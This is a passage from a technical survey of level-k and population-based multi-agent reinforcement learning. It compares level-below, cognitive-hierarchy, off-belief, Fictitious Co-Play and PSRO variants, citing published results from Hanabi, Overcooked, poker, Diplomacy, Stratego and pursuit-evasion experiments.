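A learner in a synchronous ladder meets many versions of the level below, which Cui and colleagues argue makes its partner more random. Early in training, a partner's value estimates are all close to zero, so under a softmax rule it would choose almost at random. Later it becomes more predictable, but the average over versions is unpredictable even when each version is predictable. If a partner always plays its first card on Monday and its second card on Tuesday, an observer who doesn't know the day can't predict its action.

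This exposes the learner to more situations, so its estimates are more reliable when a stranger does something unusual. It also means the learner can infer less from its partner's actions. If a red hint means "play your first card" in one version and "play your second card" in another, the learner can rely only on the fact that the cards are red.

To check the second effect, Cui and colleagues trained networks to infer hidden information from the actions of level-1 agents. The prediction error was 1.58 when the actions came from the final level-1 policy and 1.70 when they came from ten versions saved during training. The changing partner's actions were therefore less informative, although this test covered only the lowest trained level.

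A more direct test would be to train the levels sequentially but pair each learner with earlier saved versions of the level below as well as the final one. If the explanation is right, most of the benefit of parallel training should remain. Cui and colleagues didn't run this test, so another effect of parallel training could still be responsible.

The explanation also makes the distinction between training with one partner and training with many less clear. The synchronous learner is paired only with level k−1, but that level's policy changes during training, from nearly random play to competent play. The learner's replay buffer holds up to 131,072 past games, so it can learn from games with several versions of that policy at the same time. In practice, it trains with a mixture of partners from different stages of one level rather than from different levels.

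### All the lower levels or only the one below

The two synchronous ladders differ only in which partners the learners face, so they provide a direct comparison of level-below and all-levels training. Cui and colleagues also tested the agents with three bots that had no part in their training. Color Bot mostly gives colour hints, Rank Bot mostly gives number hints, and Clone Bot imitates the moves in 208,974 games from an online platform for human players. The average scores were:

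| Agent | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential level-below, level 5 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Synchronous level-below, level 5 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy, level 5 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Extra agent trained with the whole ladder | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

Level-below training did better than the cognitive hierarchy with every kind of partner. Its lead was 0.72 points in cross-play and 1.27 with Clone Bot. These leads are small compared with the five points that synchronous training added. Both ladders train level 1 with the same random partner, so the 0.22-point difference between their level-1 scores gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance.

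Cui and colleagues think the hierarchy did worse because its learners mostly played with weak partners. They report that the level-5 learner played with level 1 in about 37 percent of games, level 2 in 37 percent, level 3 in 20 percent and level 4 in 6 percent. (A Poisson distribution with their stated mean of 2 would give 33, 33, 22 and 11 percent.) They add that a mixture of low-level partners makes hints less reliable, which discourages the learner from giving them.

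This comparison therefore shows the effect of one set of mixing weights, which gives new levels so little influence that progress up the levels stalls. It doesn't show that training against all lower levels is worse in general. Cui and colleagues didn't test equal weights or a sequential hierarchy, and they used only one game.

The extra agent's results suggest that different weights could reverse the result. It trained in parallel with the level-below ladder, as a best response to all of it, and played with level 5 in 37 percent of games, level 4 in 37 percent and level 3 in 18 percent. It had the highest score in every column. But it also had a stronger training partner than the level-5 agent did, because it trained with level 5. In cross-play, it scored 1.15 points more than level 5, which scored 1.09 more than level 4. An ordinary level 6, trained only with level 5, might have done just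 as well, but Cui and colleagues did not train one.

### Practising with beginners

In another cooperative game, weak partners turned out to be essential. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many bowls of soup as they can. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

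1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 saved policies and train one new agent with partners drawn from them at equal rates.

This is a single step of all-levels training, without a ladder, because none of the saved policies trained as a response to another. Policies from the 32 seeds follow different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and policies from the three stages differ in skill. Saving the earlier stages requires no extra training.

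Strouse and colleagues then removed the two earlier stages, leaving only the 32 finished agents as partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with three kinds of new partner:

| New partner | All three stages | Finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent imitating human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied design and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

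Removing the earlier stages also left fewer distinct partners, so variety and low skill could each have contributed. Both explanations are supported by a further variant that used 32 finished agents with four different network designs, which raised the score with the human-imitating agent from 4.7 to 7.0. The number of partners was the same, so variety alone helped, but the score remained well below 10.6. Varying the designs brought no improvement when the early stages were included. The early stages also improved results in an experiment with 114 human participants.

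Differences between the games could explain why weak partners helped here and apparently hurt in Hanabi. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so a clumsy partner doesn't hide information, and a good cook can often do the clumsy partner's share of the work. In Hanabi, a player depends on its partner to learn what its own cards are. The mix of training partners also differed, with finished agents making up a third of the partners in the kitchen and the strongest partner making up only about 6 percent of the level-5 learner's games in the Hanabi hierarchy.

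Fictitious Co-Play hasn't carried over well to Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built bots from more than 100,000 two-player and 46,000 three-player human games, using imitation followed by reinforcement learning that kept the bots close to human play. In the two-player game, a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 144 saved policies from 36 seeds averaged 14.01 points with these bots, compared with 10.16 for plain self-play, 13.91 for other-play and 21.04 for off-belief learning. They trained the Fictitious Co-Play agent only once because it required so much computation.

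### Separating the past from the future

Off-belief learning also builds levels on a random level 0, but Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed what each level assumes about its partner. In level-below training, level k has a level-(k−1) partner throughout the game. With off-belief learning, it interprets everything its partner has already done as if level k−1 had done it, but expects its partner to play at level k from now on:

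| | Source of the partner's past actions | Source of the partner's future actions |
|---|---|---|
| Level-below training | Level k−1 | Level k−1 |
| Off-belief learning | Level k−1 | Level k |
| Self-play | The policy in training | The policy in training |

In symbols, a level-k player who has observed the history h values its position as

V(h) = E[Vₖ(τ)], with τ drawn from Bₖ₋₁(h)

Here τ is a complete record of the game so far, including the hidden cards. Bₖ₋₁(h) gives the probability of each τ if everyone had followed level k−1, and Vₖ(τ) is the expected score if everyone follows level k from that point on.

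Each level adds one step of inference to the literal meaning of a hint. For example, suppose a player thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one of its cards is playable, and its partner then hints that the card is green. A level-1 player assumes its partner hints at random, so if the colour itself doesn't change the odds, its estimate stays at 30 percent. A level-2 player assumes its partner is a level-1 player who gives useful hints. If that partner is three times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable as when it isn't, the level-2 player raises its estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent.

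The ordinary level-1 agent can't learn to give such hints, because its random partner won't use them. In off-belief learning, the level-1 agent expects a competent partner to act on the facts it receives. Hu and colleagues report that this agent scored 20.92 in self-play at level 1 without any conventions. Cui and colleagues' synchronous ladder, in which each level trains against the level below, scored 3.95 at level 1.

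Hu and colleagues prove that level 0 and the temperature of the softmax rule determine a single policy at every later level, so independent runs produce identical agents if every learner finds these policies exactly. Any level 0 that ignores private information leads to the same level 1, so the choice of level 0 matters less than in level-below training. They also prove that each level scores at least as well in self-play as the level before, apart from a term that disappears as the temperature approaches zero. Ordinary level-below training has no such guarantee, and in the 2020 experiment its self-play score fell from 7.27 at level 5 to 4.52 at level 6.

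Unlike level-below training, off-belief learning needs a simulator that can continue the game from imagined hidden cards. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the level-4 off-belief agent scored 23.76 in cross-play, against 23.29 for their extra agent. The off-belief agent scored four points higher with Color Bot, but 2.6 points lower with Rank Bot and 0.6 lower with Clone Bot.

### Levels inside a single update

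A ladder normally has a saved policy at each level, but Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a team of agents together and use levels to calculate each small update. The usual update changes each agent's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, in the direction that would raise its reward if the other agents stayed the same, even though they are all changing at the same time.

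K-level policy gradients recalculate the change, assuming that the others have already made theirs:

θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θᵢ + η ∇Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

Here θᵢ is agent i's current parameters, θ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is the other agents' parameters after their level-(k−1) update, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇Jᵢ is the direction of change in agent i's own parameters that raises its reward fastest. The update at every level starts from the current θᵢ, so a level-3 update is still one step. After taking it, the agents discard the lower-level updates.

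Suppose two robots at positions 0 and 10 want to meet, and their shared reward is −(x − y)²/2. With η = 0.8, the ordinary update moves them past each other, to 8 and 2. In the level-2 update, each robot starts from its original position but responds to where the ordinary update would put the other, which gives 1.6 and 8.4. Level 3 gives 6.7 and 3.3, and higher levels converge to about 4.4 and 5.6. Level 2 leaves the robots 6.8 apart, slightly further than the 6 of the ordinary update, so adding one level doesn't always help.

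Reddi and colleagues prove that the levels converge if the step size η is less than 1/(L(n−1)), where n is the number of agents and L limits how strongly one agent's direction can depend on the others' parameters. This bound shrinks as agents are added, for much the same reason that many firms can overshoot when they all respond at once. Under further conditions, repeated updates approach a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve by slightly changing its own policy.

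Two-level versions of existing algorithms were tested on simulated battles from the computer game StarCraft II and on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. Each result is an average over ten seeds. The two-level version of an algorithm called MAPPO had the highest win rate, or tied for it, on nine of 11 battle maps in one simulator. The two-level version of FACMAC matched or beat every other method on all eight maps in another simulator and on all four robots. On the two hardest of those maps, it was the only method to win more than 5 percent of battles.

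In tests of up to five levels, the second level usually brought most of the improvement, while computing time rose roughly in proportion to the number of levels. These results show that anticipating the level below can improve learning within a team. Because the agents trained and played with the same teammates, the results don't show whether it also helps agents play with teammates they had not trained with.

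### Where the 2021 scores stand

Newer methods have overtaken the level-k scores in Hanabi. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared several of them in cross-play and with the bots that Dizdarević and colleagues had built from human games. The first two rows give the 2021 results for comparison:

| Method | Cross-play | Bots built from human games |
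|---|---|---|
| Synchronous level-below, level 5 | 22.14 | not tested |
| Extra agent trained with the whole ladder | 23.29 | not tested |
| Plain self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 |
| Self-play guided by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote | 24.14 | 21.75 |

The best cross-play score came from self-play with an added reward for keeping actions varied, a method that has no levels. This result fits the explanation that randomness during training prevents private conventions, and it suggests that preventing them doesn't require a ladder.

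Yet when paired with the bots built from human games, the same agents did worse than plain self-play agents. Agents from separate runs can agree on a way of playing that people don't share, so a high cross-play score for a level-k agent is weak evidence that it would play well with people. Scores with these bots also drop from 19.70 to 14.92 between the two rows for off-belief learning, but the levels used different learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not be the cause.

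Cross-play between seeds may also be too easy a test, because every agent comes from the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) lists the study by Cui and colleagues among those that used only one implementation. Wolski and colleagues tested other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game, with 11 implementations that all played competently. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The similar scores support the use of cross-play between seeds, although Wolski and colleagues note that the result may not extend to other algorithms or games.

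They also criticise pairing every seed with every other seed and treating the results as independent, because one bad run lowers the score of many pairings. The level-k study had only five seeds, so its reported uncertainties may be too small, which matters when differences are as narrow as 0.72 points.

Newer games have been harder for these methods. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, off-belief learning at level 4 scored 2.8 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for other-play. In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, Fictitious Co-Play scored between 1 and 46 across six layouts. Chirra and colleagues did much better on both games by having language models write policies as code and test them in self-play. When paired with each other, policies from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in the same version of Yokai and between 130 and 218 in Overcooked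 V2.

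## Training experiments in competitive games

In competitive games, two programs that learn by playing each other can adapt so closely to one another's habits that they do badly against anyone else, much as private conventions lower cross-play scores in Hanabi. Training against a mixture of saved policies should reduce this problem, and researchers have tried it in laser tag, poker and several board games. Few of their experiments changed only the mixture, so good results for all-levels training often have other possible causes.

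### Overfitting to an opponent

Lanctot and colleagues measured the problem in games on a small grid, where two players move at the same time and each sees only the squares nearby. In laser tag, a player earns a point by hitting the opponent twice with a light beam, which sends the opponent back to a starting square. A game lasts 1,000 steps.

They first trained pairs of independent learners, with neither policy frozen. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then matched every first player with every second player for 100 games. The results form a table called a joint-policy-correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the scores of players that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of strangers. If D is the average combined reward on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from meeting a stranger is

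R = (D − O) / D

On the smallest map, players that trained together earned 30.44 points between them and strangers earned 20.03, a loss of 34 percent.

Lanctot and colleagues then trained a ten-level version of their parallel ladder, "deep cognitive hierarchies". It ran 20 training processes at once, one for each player at each level. Each process adjusted its mixing weights according to how well the lower-level policies were doing. Every so often it saved its own policy to a shared disk and loaded the others, so it was always training against slightly outdated opponents. The table gives the combined rewards and the losses:

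| Game | Independent, together | Independent, strangers | Loss | Hierarchy, together | Hierarchy, strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
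| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

(For the middle map, Lanctot and colleagues print losses of 62.5 and 8.2 percent, which don't match their own averages. The table uses the averages.)

On the largest map, the level-k hierarchy nearly tripled the score between agents that had not trained together. In the last two games there was little room for improvement, probably because the players didn't need to coordinate, and the hierarchy scored lower than the independent learners.

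Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, agents that drew a policy from the whole mixture had a loss of 25 percent at level 3, 16 percent at level 5 and 15 percent at level 10. The level-10 policy alone had losses of 15, 27 and 12 percent on the three maps, so the mixture helped on the two smaller maps but not on the largest.

Both methods used the same games and learning algorithm, but the hierarchy had levels, mixed them and trained ten times as many policies. Lanctot and colleagues didn't train a level-below ladder on these maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mixture was necessary. In Hanabi, level-below training also removed the gap between playing with familiar partners and playing with strangers at the same level.

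### Mixing weights in poker

Lanctot and colleagues also used Leduc poker, a game small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player bets one chip, receives a private card and bets again. Then a public card is turned up, and a final round of betting follows. A private card that matches the public one wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

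Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver published in 2016, trains a learner against the equal-weight average of its past policies and trains a second network to imitate that average. PSRO and the parallel hierarchy lowered exploitability faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play reached lower exploitability in the end. However, PSRO and the hierarchy won more chips than neural fictitious self-play against two fixed opponents, a random player and a player close to equilibrium, presumably because their training involved recognising and exploiting particular opponents.

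The methods in this comparison differed in more than the weights. The second network in neural fictitious self-play averages the actions at every decision, whereas PSRO picks one saved policy at the start and keeps it for the whole game. Lanctot and colleagues think averaging at every decision is more accurate late in a hand, which matters in poker.

Their settings for the hierarchy allow a cleaner comparison. They forced a share of the training games to use every lower level equally often, and tried shares of 10, 25 and 40 percent. A regression over all their runs, with the other settings held fixed, estimates that raising this share from 10 to 40 percent lowered exploitability by about 0.48 chips with two players. With three players, it lowered the total that the players could gain by best-responding by 0.66 chips. Doubling the level lowered the same measures by about 0.18 and 0.33 chips.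 Weighting the lower levels more evenly therefore brought the players closer to equilibrium, though the forced games also improved the program's estimates of how good each policy was, which could explain part of the effect. The smallest share worked best for winning chips from fixed opponents.

### Latest opponent or all past opponents in Diplomacy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) came closest to directly testing the two kinds of training. Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding more than half of them. All seven players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. Units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player.

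The number of possible orders is far too large for an exact best response, so the program improves its play one turn at a time:

1. It samples a few sets of orders that the other six players might give.
2. It samples some candidate orders for itself.
3. It works out the position that each candidate would lead to against each set, and estimates its value with a neural network.
4. It chooses the candidate with the highest average value.

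After playing many games this way, the method trains a new network to predict the chosen orders and the game results. This network is the next policy. The level-0 policy was a network trained to imitate human play, using games from a collection of about 150,000.

Anthony and colleagues compared three versions of their training method. Iterated best response (IBR) samples the opponents' orders from the latest policy, so it is a form of level-below training. FPPI-2 picks one past policy uniformly at random and samples all six opponents' orders from it. IBR and FPPI-2 both used the latest value network and drew half their candidate orders from the latest policy and half from the human-imitation network, so they differed only in the opponents. FPPI-1 trained its network to imitate the average of all the responses so far, and its candidate orders and values also came from older networks.

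The table shows the average score, in percent, of one agent playing against six copies of another. An even share is 14.3 percent, and the numbers are accurate to about half a point:

| One agent | Against six DipNet agents | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six IBR | Against six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet (imitates people) | 14.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| IBR | 20.7 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
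| FPPI-2 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

FPPI-2 had a small advantage over IBR. A lone FPPI-2 agent scored 13.8 percent among IBR agents, while a lone IBR agent scored 10.9 percent among FPPI-2 agents. A lone IBR agent playing against six copies of an IBR agent from a different training run scored 12.9 percent, slightly less than an even share. This suggests that copies of the same policy may coordinate a little better with one another than with an outsider, even in a competitive game.

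Anthony and colleagues repeated the comparison with other sources of candidate orders. Here each agent played against six opponents drawn from the final agents of all the versions:

| Source of candidate orders | Latest opponents | Past opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation only | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Past policies | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| Past policies and human imitation | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| Latest policy | 16.0 | 17.4 |
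| Latest policy and human imitation | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Average | 14.3 | 14.5 |

On average, responding to all past policies made almost no difference. It added a little over a point when candidates came from the latest policy and subtracted up to 1.4 points when they came from past policies. The other choices mattered more. For example, when the opponents were past policies, also using old value networks lowered the average from 14.5 to 9.9 percent. A designer who keeps old policies as opponents would therefore do better to judge positions with the newest network.

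Training against past opponents didn't make the final network less exploitable either. The strongest exploiters that Anthony and colleagues found, when given four sampled sets of orders, won at least 34 percentage points more than an even share against IBR, 36 against FPPI-1 and 41 against FPPI-2. Weaker exploiters, which relied on networks from other sources, gained 13, 26 and 14 points. These figures are lower bounds on how exploitable the final networks are, and they don't cover FPPI-2's average policy, which is the whole set of saved networks.

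Nearly every IBR policy beat all its earlier ancestors, even though each policy trains only to beat the one before. Training this way might have produced a cycle, with later policies losing to earlier ones.

### Why inexact responses helped

Anthony and colleagues looked for an explanation in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides some coins among several fields and tries to win the most fields. With two players, ten coins and three fields, each player has 66 possible divisions. Exact iterated best response made no progress. Every fixed division loses to some other division, as 5-3-2 does to 6-4-0, so the policy remained as exploitable as possible at every level. Exact fictitious play steadily became less exploitable.

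Iterated best response improved greatly with sampled responses in the three- to five-player versions of the games. Each decision depends on a random sample of opponents' moves and candidate moves, so the response varies from game to game, and the network that imitates it learns to randomise. Iterated best response still usually ended further from equilibrium than training against past policies did, but in two of the three games the two methods gave about the same result at their best settings.

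The experiment suggests why theory and practice differ on level-below training. The cycles in rock-paper-scissors depend on each learner switching completely to one action. A learner that makes only a partial, noisy improvement on the last policy keeps some of the old behaviour, which has an effect similar to averaging. Starting from human play probably also helped in Diplomacy. Many orders in Diplomacy are bad, so for a long time a program can improve by avoiding mistakes that any opponent would punish.

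### When parallel levels don't settle

Training many levels one after another takes a long time, but training them in parallel can fail to converge. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) tested the parallel hierarchy of Lanctot and colleagues on random zero-sum games with up to 120 actions, where a computer can find exact best responses, and found that it almost never converged.

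The levels become unstable when a low level changes its policy after it has stopped improving. It trains against an estimated equilibrium of the levels below, and a small random error in the estimate can make a different action the best response. The next level then faces a different opponent and changes too, and so do the levels above it. Reducing the size of the updates over time let the levels settle, but slowly. Because the number of levels is fixed, the hierarchy also can't reach an equilibrium that needs more policies than it has levels.

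McAleer and colleagues kept the parallel training but froze the levels in order. In their pipeline, the lowest unfinished level trains only against frozen policies. When it stops improving, the program freezes it and adds a new level at the top. The higher levels train early against opponents that are still changing, but each must finish training against frozen ones. If the final responses are exact, the result is the same as double oracle, so the pipeline converges to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

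In random games with 60 actions, the pipeline approached equilibrium much faster than the parallel hierarchy, ordinary PSRO or a single policy trained against its own latest version. In Leduc poker, with three training processes for each method, the pipeline reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a version in which all the processes trained against the same mixture. The parallel hierarchy never became hard to exploit.

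These results are compatible with those from Hanabi, where training the levels in parallel improved scores, because the experiments had different aims. The Hanabi experiment measured how well a learner plays with strangers, and training with a partner that keeps changing prepares it for that. The experiments in competitive games aimed for an exact equilibrium, which requires the lower levels to stop changing.

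McAleer and colleagues also give an example of a mixture that leaves out too many opponents. In rectified PSRO, each policy's successor trains only against opponents that the policy beats or ties. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that earns 0.4 against each of the other three. Once the library contains rock, paper and scissors, the successor to rock trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against this mixture and the fourth action earns 0.4, so the learner chooses rock again. In the same way, paper leads to paper and scissors to scissors, so the method stops without finding the fourth action. Double oracle trains against all three at once. The fourth action then earns 0.4 and the other three earn 0, so the learner chooses the fourth action.

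A larger test used Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces and hides their ranks from the opponent. After 820,000 training games, the pipeline won 71 percent of its games against four existing programs, and at least 65 percent against each. Those programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players, and the test didn't include a ladder in which each level trains against the level below for comparison.

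### Training against one opponent at a time

Against an unknown opponent from a mixture, the same action can lead to very different results. The learner also spends much of its time on opponents that earlier learners have already trained against. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, avoid both problems with a method for two players called Mixed-Oracles. At each level, the program does the following:

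1. It trains a learner against the opponent's newest policy only, as in level-below training.
2. It stores the learner's action values with those from earlier levels, one set for each opponent policy.
3. It averages the stored values, using the current mixing weights, and saves the policy that picks the action with the highest average.

If Qₕ holds the values learned against opponent h and wₕ is that opponent's weight, the combined value of action a after observation o is

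Q(o, a) = w₀Q₀(o, a) + w₁Q₁(o, a) + … + wₖ₋₁Qₖ₋₁(o, a)

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the mixture is 40 percent rock and 60 percent paper. Rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −1 against rock, and −1, 0 and 1 against paper. Their average values against the mixture are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the program saves paper as its response. This is correct, even though no learner ever played against the mixture.

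This calculation is exact in a single-round game but approximate in a longer one. Each set of values assumes that the player will keep responding to one known opponent, which a player facing a mixture can't do. In the version that Smith and colleagues tested, the weights also stay fixed throughout a game, even if the opponent's first moves reveal which policy it is using.

Their second method, Mixed-Opponents, combines the opponents instead of the responses. It averages the action values of the opponent's saved policies to create one new opponent and trains the learner against it. Two policies that prefer different actions may both give a fairly high value to a third action, which the new opponent will then choose. This can lead the learner to a response that the original mixture would not have produced.

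Smith and colleagues compared Mixed-Oracles and Mixed-Opponents with ordinary PSRO, using equilibrium weights throughout. They measured how much players could gain by switching to any policy found during training or to a separate set of test policies. In a game about harvesting apples that grow back more slowly when few are left, Mixed-Oracles needed about a quarter as many training steps as PSRO, and players could gain about 30 percent less by switching. In Leduc poker, both methods did about as well as PSRO with far fewer steps. Mixed-Opponents also works with more than two players, and in a three-player harvesting game it matched PSRO in half the time.

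In these tests, each method used training settings chosen for its own kind of opponent, so the new methods started with smaller training budgets. Smith and colleagues reran the harvesting game with the same settings for all three methods. The new methods still found solutions as good as or better than PSRO's in fewer steps, so in that game at least, the savings don't come only from the choice of settings.

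In a standard ladder, each learner practises against the same opponents its policy is meant to respond to. Mixed-Oracles shows that these can differ. Its learners practise only against the newest policy, as in level-below training, but the saved policy responds to the whole library.

### Recursive reasoning before each move

In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) built both kinds of response into agents that learn together without saving a policy at each level. Each agent learns a model of how the others react to its actions. Before moving, it works through the levels in order, starting from level 0, which usually chooses at random.

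In GR2-L, an agent at level k responds to opponents at level k−1. In GR2-M, it responds to a mixture of opponents at lower levels, weighted by a Poisson distribution as in the cognitive hierarchy model. The two versions therefore behave almost alike when the Poisson mean is large.

Wen and colleagues prove that, in both GR2-L and GR2-M, once a level reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises, all higher levels can stay there. For GR2-L, this follows from the same fixed-point argument as before. For GR2-M, the level's action is a best response to the mixture of levels below it. In equilibrium it is also a best response to itself, so it remains a best response when the new level joins the mixture. They also prove that, in two-player games with a single move, learning with recursive reasoning is stable near an equilibrium under mild conditions, whereas independent learning is not.

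These proofs don't show that either version is better. Wen and colleagues report that their agents clearly outperformed earlier opponent-modelling methods in experiments on small matrix games and on a task where several agents have to spread out to different targets.

### What each new level costs

The main work in each PSRO level is training the new policies and playing test games to fill in the payoff table. In a two-player game with K policies per player, adding one policy for each player creates 2K + 1 new cells. Smith and colleagues typically played 30 games per cell, so a library of 100 policies per player would require 300,000 test games. Level-below and equal-weight training don't require these test games.

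Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) removed the payoff table in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* but kept weights that depend on results. During training, their program adjusts the mixture to give more weight to the saved opponents that do best against the current learner, so the learner must find a policy that holds up against its toughest saved opponent.

Suppose the opponent's library in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. Double oracle puts all the weight on paper, so its learner chooses scissors and loses to rock. A learner trained with Zhou and colleagues' method should throw paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns 1/3 a round on average against either opponent. An opponent can win at most 2/3 a round on average from this policy, compared with 1 from a policy that always throws scissors. Zhou and colleagues report that in Leduc poker and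 an even smaller poker game, their method was as hard to exploit as earlier versions of PSRO while using a tenth of the data and a fiftieth of the running time.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, reduced the number of games needed for training. Ordinary PSRO runs a separate set of training games for each player's new policy. Their method plays one set of games, with every player drawing from the current mixture, and then trains all the new policies on the records of those games.

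The learners can't try out new actions while they train, so they know little about actions that the saved policies rarely take. In the smaller poker game this hardly mattered, because the records covered every situation. In Leduc poker, the basic method stopped improving while PSRO continued. Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies:

- The cautious version copies the existing mixture wherever the records contain too few examples. It did better than the basic method but remained well behind PSRO, even with the best possible threshold for "too few".
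- The exploring version replaces some of the players' actions while it collects the games. Random replacements worked best at a rate of 10 percent and did harm above 40 percent. Replacements from the policies still in training worked best at 50 percent and came close to PSRO.
- The hybrid version uses the exploring method for most levels but trains the players separately at every tenth level. It matched PSRO.

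Two-player PSRO uses 2 million training games for 100 levels, with 10,000 games per training run. The exploring version uses 1 million, and the hybrid version uses 1.1 million. The results are averages over three seeds.

The best exploring version also changes the opponents. During data collection, half of each player's actions come from a policy still in training, so the learners prepare partly for the next level as well as the levels below. Bighashdel and colleagues think this is why the method improved faster than PSRO at first.

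They also prove a bound on the harm from exploration. If the learners find responses within ε of the best against the altered opponents, the final mixture is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where δ is the exploration rate and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. But at δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, this bound is at least R. No player can gain more than R by switching strategies, so the proof guarantees nothing at that setting, and only the experiments support using it.

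The savings reported since 2017 can't be multiplied together. Parallel training shortens the wait without reducing the number of training games, and may even increase it. The other methods save different resources and use different baselines. The saving from shared records also depends on the number of roles in the game. If there is only one role, each level has only one learner, so there is nothing to share. With seven separate roles, the method could in principle cut the number of training games by a factor of seven. Bighashdel and colleagues tested it only with two sides, including three simulated movement games in which they grouped the players into two teams. In those three games, the exploring version again came about as close to equilibrium as PSRO.

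## Tests against opponents of unknown level

Level-k training tunes each policy in a library to one level of opponent. The player usually doesn't know its opponent's level at the start of a game, so it doesn't know which policy to use.

A policy trained against the wrong level of opponent can perform much worse. In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) trained teams of two drones to catch a third in a simulated city. The team trained against a level-0 evader caught it in 80 percent of games but caught a level-1 evader in only 3 percent. The team trained against the level-1 evader caught it in 60 percent of games and the level-0 evader in 10 percent.

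Researchers have tried three ways to handle an opponent of unknown level. The player can estimate the opponent's level and use the policy one level higher, or it can learn from reward when to switch between saved policies. The designer can instead train one new policy against all the levels, so the player does not have to choose between policies.

### Estimating the level

In *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Guan and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which picks the level that makes the observed moves most probable. If the game has passed through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the likelihood of level k is

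L(k) = P(s₁ | s₀, k) × P(s₂ | s₁, k) × … × P(s_N | s_N₋₁, k)

Each factor is the probability of the next state if the opponent is at level k. The player then uses level k+1, or its own highest level if that is lower.

For example, suppose a level-1 evader turns left at 80 percent of forks and a level-2 evader at 40 percent. If the evader turns left twice and then right, the likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for level 1 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for level 2. The pursuer therefore treats the evader as level 1, but if both levels are equally common, it has only a 57 percent chance of being right.

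Guan and colleagues tested their policies on an 18 by 18 grid with obstacles and random wind, where each vehicle can see the other's position. They fixed one player at level 2, varied the other's level and simulated 1,500 games for each pair. The table shows the win percentages of the player whose level varied:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer, against a level-2 evader | 48.5 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
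| Evader, against a level-2 pursuer | 47.5 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.1 |

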